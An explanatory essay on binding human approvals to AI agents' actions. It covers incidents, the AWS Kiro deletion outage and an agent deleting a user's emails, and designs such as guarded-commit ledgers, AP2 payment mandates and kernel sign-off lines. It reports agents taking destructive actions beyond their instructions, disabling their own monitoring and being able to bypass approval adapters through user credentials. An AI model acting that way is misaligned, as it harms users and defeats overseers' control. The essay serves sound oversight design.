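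Amazon does not dispute the interruption. It affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of two regions in mainland China, according to The Decoder. In a public reply, Amazon attributed it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company had told the Financial Times that by default Kiro requests authorisation before any action, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action.

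The engineer's wide access made the deletion possible, but Kiro reportedly made the decision to delete the environment. Amazon's public reply addresses only the access. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment by hand, but might not have chosen to.

"User error" is also vague about who the user was. One employee may have run Kiro and another set up the permissions. If the engineer did not know how broad those permissions were, blaming the engineer alone would create what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

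Neither account establishes what the engineer approved. The engineer might have approved the deletion when Kiro proposed it, or might have turned off the approval prompts beforehand. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI resolve the problem "without intervention", which suggests that nobody reviewed each step. Amazon has not confirmed this.

The two sides also disagree about an earlier outage, which the Financial Times linked to another Amazon coding tool. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. The next day, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the earlier outage happened elsewhere in Amazon, but the company did not explain.

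After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. Amazon presents this as a general safeguard, which fits its explanation that the access was at fault. The rule also requires the second approver that employees said was missing, so it does not show which account is right.

Amazon's retail business had separate outages in March. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that junior and mid-level engineers there would need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026) and later said it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reported a 90-day programme requiring two reviews for each change to 335 critical retail systems. That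 requirement could be consistent with Amazon's denial if it covers all changes, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

### What failed in each case

| Case | Scope | Information | Enforcement | Approver's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | One action could cover 50 patients' claims | Doctors reportedly saw no patient files | Denials needed a doctor's signature | Formal authority, but little effective authority if the reports are right |
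| Yue's inbox | Clear: suggest only | She did not know the instruction had stopped working | Nothing held deletions back | Full authority over her own inbox |
| AWS outage | Access was wider than Amazon expected | Nobody has established what the engineer saw | No second person had to approve | Technical power to make the change, but doubtful authority to make it alone |

Cigna already had the kind of approval step that Yue needed, but a doctor could complete it without considering the patient. Stricter enforcement would only have produced more signatures. More time and fuller records would have helped Cigna's doctors but not Yue, who had no chance to judge any deletion before it happened. At AWS, a second approver might have stopped the change if they could see that it involved deleting the environment.

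An agent can also exceed its scope by misreading what a person meant. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as wider permission than intended, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### How far to trust the accounts

These cases became public because something went wrong. People rarely post about an agent that waited for confirmation, so the reports cannot show how often agents ignore instructions to wait or whether approval steps prevent more harm than they miss. They also leave out failures that nobody has noticed. Cigna had used its system for more than a decade before ProPublica described it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two incidents that it rated "critical".

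Details change when incidents are retold. Yue lost more than 200 emails, but Crawford told her audience that the agent had deleted the "entire inbox". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has a summary labeled as AI-generated. In the Cigna case, InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* called the 2025 ruling a partial summary judgment, which would mean the judge had weighed the evidence. He had only decided which claims could proceed.

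The people giving these accounts often have something at stake. Cigna is defending lawsuits, and Amazon sells Kiro to other companies. Some of the Amazon employees who spoke to the Financial Times doubted the value of the AI tools Amazon was pressing them to use. ProPublica relied partly on former Cigna staff who would not be named, and it disclosed that Cigna insures its own employees.

Internal documents can have this problem too. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a document prepared for a meeting about the retail outages, which originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Someone removed the phrase before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The edit could have corrected a mistake or hidden an embarrassing finding. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools,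 and that the engineer in that case followed bad advice an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

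## Designs that record each judgement separately

The hospital's log entry, "approved by coordinator, 14:02", would be more useful if it stated exactly what the coordinator approved and if the software had to check the entry before sending anything. Engineers have worked out parts of such a system for code changes and payments, and open-source developers have long used a simpler version. None of these designs was built for a request like the hospital's, where four people each have the right to decide one question.

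### Guarded commits

Before agents, the person who approved a code change on GitHub usually also held the login that merged it. Now an agent may hold that login while a person reviews the change elsewhere. If the agent merges before the reviewer approves, or merges a different version from the one reviewed, the review has no effect. *Guarded Commits*, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, proposes that software check the approval immediately before any outside action that is hard to reverse.

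One design stores each decision in a ledger, a log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Each entry contains the reviewer's identity and credentials, the answer (approve, edit or reject), the time and the version of the organisation's approval policy. It also contains a snapshot of the evidence on the review screen, such as the changed lines and the test results, and a hash of the approved item. The hash is a short code computed from the item's contents, so changing one character produces a different hash.

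A separate program, the adapter, is the only part of the system that holds the credential for the action. The agent has to ask the adapter to merge the code, and the adapter does so only if four conditions hold:

1. The work passed through the approval step that its route required. The software running the work reports the route, because the model's own account could be wrong.
2. The decision was made under the same policy version and ledger contents that the system fixed at the start.
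3. The item is identical to the approved one. If the reviewer edited it, the ledger holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.
4. Any reuse of an earlier decision, or any automatic rule that replaced the reviewer, was valid.

If a reviewer approves a change at 10:00 and the agent adds a line at 10:05, the third condition fails and the adapter blocks the merge. The conditions don't guarantee that approved work goes ahead, so the lost approvals that Deng and colleagues found would need a separate remedy.

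This design works only if the agent cannot access the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands in an environment where they can access the user's credentials, so an agent could bypass the adapter. An organisation could prevent this by blocking the agent's network access to the merge service, or by giving the adapter a short-lived token that works for one approved action. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar design called SUDP, in which a custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation the user approved.

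### Reusing an earlier decision

Checking every action could mean asking people the same question repeatedly. The design can therefore reuse an earlier decision if the policy version is the same, the new case matches the old one, and the earlier reviewer's credentials still meet the requirement. For a code change, the repository, the changed lines and the test results must all match exactly, apart from trivial differences such as line endings.

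Each reuse of a decision creates a new entry that points back to the original. Unlike an "always allow" setting, this kind of reuse covers only a case that someone has already judged.

Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 recorded decisions to estimate how many reviews the system could skip and how often it would then differ from the human reviewer.

| Recorded decisions | Number | Reviews skipped by reuse | Share of all decisions that then differed | Reviews skipped with automatic rules added | Share of all decisions that then differed |
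|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations of Wikipedia articles | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Suggestions from a writing assistant | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | No rule tested | No rule tested |

Reusing earlier decisions saved almost nothing for code, where exact repeats are rare. It saved far more for translations and writing suggestions, but about a third of the reused translation decisions and 38% of the reused writing decisions differed from the reviewer's. This is probably because the system matched cases without comparing the content under review. For writing suggestions, it compared the preceding text and the prompt template but not the suggestion itself.

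The automatic rule for translations did worse. It skipped review for short, low-risk passages that had passed checks on vocabulary and structure, but people had decided differently in roughly 63% of the extra cases it let through. Many had smoothed awkward sentences or moved phrases, and the checks could not detect the need for these edits. The ledger recorded the rule behind each decision, so the researchers could trace the extra disagreements to it.

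The replay shows that software can build these records from ordinary work and recover the approved items later. All 252,386 stored items produced the same hash again. Nobody reviewed anything during the test, so it does not show whether people would decide better. The recorded decisions may also have been wrong, so a result that differs from them is not necessarily a mistake. The data contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the researchers invented some to test the credential check. They tested the first condition on 999 artificial plans, and the software classified all of them correctly. They did not test whether an agent could get around the adapter, or compare the design with an approval system already in use.

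### Tying a payment to an amount and a payee

European payment law already requires a narrow form of binding. For most online payments, a customer must prove her identity with two of three things: something she knows, something she has and something she is. She might use a password and her phone. Article 5 of the EU's technical rules, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The payment provider must show her the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If she confirms €80 to a bookshop, the code becomes invalid if the amount changes to €90 or the payee changes to another shop.

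The rule also covers batches of payments. The Central Bank of Malta asked whether a code must be linked to every account in a file, even if the file lists thousands. In *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, the European Banking Authority (EBA) answered that it must, and that adding, changing or removing any account number invalidates the code. By the same principle, approval for 4,200 invitations would lapse if the agent added one patient.

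Binding protects only the details it includes. For a batch, Article 5 lists the total and the payees but not each payee's share, so moving €100 between two employees on a payroll would not clearly invalidate the code. Dynamic linking also does not cover what the customer is buying.

### Two mandates for one purchase

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, separates authorisation of a purchase from authorisation of the payment. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two mandates, which are signed digital statements of what an agent may do. The Checkout Mandate authorises the purchase of particular items, and the merchant checks it. The Payment Mandate authorises the payment. The company that supplies the payment credential checks it, as do the merchant's payment processor and, where relevant, the card network. A hash of the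 merchant's signed checkout links both mandates to the same basket.

If the user is present, the agent prepares the mandates and a "trusted surface" shows them to her for approval. This surface must run on ordinary code without a language model, which makes it harder for a manipulated agent to show her one basket and get her signature for another.

AP2 also allows the company behind the agent to sign with its own key, instead of the user, after she approves. In a dispute, that signature would be the company's claim that she agreed.

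In AP2, a user who will be away signs "open" mandates that set limits in advance, such as a budget and a list of allowed payment methods. She might authorise a pair of running shoes in her size for up to €120, from any of three shops, by Friday. When the agent finds a pair for €95, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact basket and sends them with hers. The merchant checks the shoes against her limits, and the payment companies check the price. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, a merchant that cannot resolve one of the limits can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final purchase.

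The specification also places two limits on an absent user's approval. It recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and it forbids the agent to present another until the previous one has been rejected, so that one approval doesn't authorize several purchases.

These records show that the user set the limits and the agent chose the shoes, whereas a single log line would merge the two decisions. However, ordinary code has to be able to check each limit. It can check "under €120" but not "comfortable for a marathon", so the agent would have to judge comfort.

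The companies involved also hold different parts of the evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports the concern that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. This could still happen under AP2, because the payment companies receive the Payment Mandate while the merchant and the agent hold the Checkout Mandate. According to the specification, an automatic way to retrieve the Checkout Mandate would be very useful, but the specification does not define one and leaves others to handle disputes. The mandates are also optional in the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through agents. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* defines them as an extension that operates only if the merchant and the platform both support it.

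### Paying in Europe while the customer is away

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's guide *Agentic AI in payments* (2026), a customer can generally agree by contract to a series of payments by an agent, but authentication is a separate requirement. An open mandate does not fix the exact price or the shop, so it does not obviously satisfy dynamic linking, the European rule that ties authentication to a specific amount and payee.

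Payments that a merchant starts under a standing agreement, such as a monthly subscription, can avoid fresh authentication. *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence* (Grabowski and Costea, 2026) concludes that payments by agents are not equivalent to these. *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about the EU's planned payment regulation when the agent is buying something at the customer's request. A standing agreement between the customer and the merchant would still qualify.

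The new regulation is not yet law. The EU's member governments adopted their position on 29 October 2026, but as of early November the European Parliament had not yet voted (Berryman 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The measures would start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

### Sign-off lines and separation of duties

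Linux kernel developers have recorded separate judgements in plain text for two decades. Every change needs a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. By adding it, the person certifies that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence, but not that the code works. A reviewer adds "Reviewed-by" after examining the change and finding it technically acceptable, and a tester adds "Tested-by" after running it successfully. A maintainer who adds "Acked-by" may be accepting only the part that affects their own area.

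The Linux kernel's guidance on AI tools forbids agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally make the certification it represents. The person submitting the change must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the tool, which keeps the person's legal statement apart from the record of how the code was produced.

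These lines are easy to understand but technically weak, since anyone can type one. Under the guidance, an author who substantially revises a change should remove review and test lines that no longer apply. A hash would detect any alteration automatically, but it would not show whether the alteration corrected a spelling or introduced a security hole.

Other designers disagree about whose name an agent's action should carry. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) runs agents under the scientist's own identity, so a computing job reaches the shared scheduler under her name whether she or the agent submitted it. This lets the facility hold her to her existing limits. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that an agent should have its own identity and act only under a recorded delegation from a user. This makes it easier to tell the agent's choices from the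 user's.

Separation of duties is the rule that the person who prepares an action may not also approve it. In accounting, for example, an employee who enters an invoice cannot authorise its payment. GitHub has long prevented developers from approving their own pull requests. It extends this rule to agents by preventing whoever gave Copilot a task from supplying a required approval. Otherwise, a developer could approve Copilot's change as if a colleague had written it.

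A required approval keeps a second person involved only if it comes from a person, and GitHub now lets projects count approvals from Copilot's reviewer. A second person may also ask the same question as the first. For example, two programmers can both check that a change works without either checking its licence. Projects can partly address this by assigning "code owners" to particular files and requiring their approval, but a file's owner is not necessarily entitled to decide every question about it.

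### Four records for one mailing

The hospital could combine these ideas by replacing its "Approve" button with four records. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Record | Who decides | Evidence shown | Limits | Expires | Reopens if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Doctor who leads the study | Selection criteria, number excluded for each reason, 100 selected and 100 rejected patients chosen at random | These 4,200 people | After 30 days | Anyone joins the list or the criteria change |
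| Data use | Data-access committee | Records and fields to search, purpose, everyone who will receive names | One clinic's records, for this study, up to 5,000 people | After 90 days | The agent needs another source, field or recipient, or more people |
| Content | Study coordinator | Full message as a patient would see it | This exact text | After 60 days | Any word changes |
| Scale | Head of the research office | Places available, expected replies, staff time | 4,200 in total, at most 600 each weekday | After 14 days | The total or daily number rises, or staffing falls |

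The committee has to decide before the agent searches, so the hospital needs one check on access to the medical records and another on the mailing. An adapter holds the password for the mailing service and checks all four recorded judgements before each day's batch. Checking only when the agent schedules the mailing would be too early because, as Zhou and Zhang note, someone may withdraw an approval while a message is waiting to go out. If the agent hands the mailing to a second agent, Ibrahim and Li would require the second agent to have narrower permission, so it could send the letters but not open medical records.

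The records also show how much each person checked. The doctor did not read 4,200 files. If she found no mistakes among the 100 selected patients, she could be about 95% confident that less than 3% of the list was wrong, though that could still be more than 100 people. Checking the 100 rejected patients gives her a chance to notice if the agent is wrongly leaving people out.

The head of the office can make a similar calculation. If 5% of patients reply and each call takes ten minutes, 4,200 invitations would produce 210 calls, or 35 hours of work. At 600 invitations a day, that is about five hours of calls a day for seven days.

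Suppose the agent now tries to expand the list to 9,000 people by searching for volunteers at two other clinics. The committee's record covers only one clinic, so it should block this search. If the committee agrees to the wider search, the doctor has to judge the 4,800 new people, but her decision about the first 4,200 stands until it expires. The head of the office has to reconsider because 9,000 invitations would bring about 450 calls for 150 places. The coordinator has nothing new to decide.

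| Change | Eligibility | Data use | Content | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List grows from 4,200 to 9,000 | Reopens for the 4,800 new people | Reopens | Stands | Reopens |
| Message gets a corrected telephone number | Stands | Stands | Reopens | Stands |
| Message now quotes each patient's latest blood-sugar result | Stands | Reopens | Reopens | Stands |

The last change uses medical data for a purpose that the committee has not considered, although it looks like a change of wording. A rule based on a hash of the message would reopen only the content record. The hospital would need a second rule, such as one that reopens the data-use record whenever the message draws on a new field from the patient records. The system's designers have to anticipate these connections.

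The four records authorise the mailing within the hospital, but they supply neither the patients' consent nor a lawful basis for using the data.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider only one person deciding at each approval step. They expect their conditions to extend to several people with different roles, such as a code owner, a security reviewer and a lawyer. They leave open how to handle conflicts of interest and requests that pass from one person to another, both of which the hospital's version would need to address.

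### More questions and less attention

Keeping four records means asking people more questions, which could make them less careful. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces "rubber-stamp approvals".

Sending each question only to the person entitled to answer it limits the burden. The coordinator still gets one question about the original mailing, but it is now one they can answer. Asking only about what has changed also limits the burden. The three changes in the table raise six questions, compared with twelve if every change reopened all four records.

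However, some of the burden moves elsewhere. A data-access committee that serves forty studies could have a long queue, which would delay the mailing. The committee could approve routine searches in advance. AWS advises limiting any such standing permission to a specific command, pattern of inputs or resource, and making sure someone can revoke it. Riskier actions should not qualify, or should need regular reconfirmation. AWS also recommends using fixed rules to decide which requests need a person, rather than a model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent. If nobody answers in time, the request should normally go to another reviewer or stay blocked. In the hospital, that reviewer must have the same right to decide, so an unanswered question about data use could not pass to the coordinator.

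Showing only changes can also hide a problem that builds up slowly. An agent that adds 40 patients a day never proposes a large change, but after 120 days it has added 4,800. The limits should therefore apply to the running total, and the screen should show the original figure beside the new one.

### Who answers for the whole mailing

The mailing could be a mistake even if each of the four people made a sound decision. For example, the invitations might arrive in the same week as letters announcing that the diabetes clinic is closing. None of the four records covers this overlap, and each person could truthfully say their own part was in order.

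The hospital should therefore name an owner for the whole mailing, perhaps the lead doctor. The owner would see the four decisions and any objections, could stop the mailing at any time, and would have to answer patients' complaints about it. But she could not overrule the committee on data use, because her approval would then again settle questions that other people should decide.

A fifth approver could easily click without reading, since four earlier approvals suggest that everything is fine. It would help to ask the owner a question that nobody else has answered, such as whether anything else happening at the hospital is a reason to delay. She could also be accountable for the process without approving every mailing, as a bank's head of lending is for small loans, as long as she checks samples and can halt the agent.

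### A precise record of a careless yes

The doctor could approve the list without opening any of the 200 sample files. The ledger would still record her name, the exact list, the evidence on her screen and the policy in force, just as it would if she had studied every file. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that their checks cannot show whether a reviewer decided correctly. Better presentation doesn't solve this either, since volunteers using the Cumulative Consent Ledger still approved 24% of unsafe requests.

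A detailed record could make blame less fair. If the record shows that a doctor had 200 files on her screen, an investigator might treat this as proof that she had time to read them, and hold her responsible for a schedule that someone else set. The record should therefore include how many other requests she had that day and how long she had for this one.

Even so, a precise record can narrow down where a mistake arose. The doctor had a chance to notice an ineligible patient only if that patient was among the 100 files she was shown. If the patient was elsewhere on the list, the investigator should look at the agent's selection and at whoever decided that a sample of 100 was enough. The old entry, "approved by coordinator, 14:02", did not show which of these had happened, and it named someone who had no right to decide eligibility.
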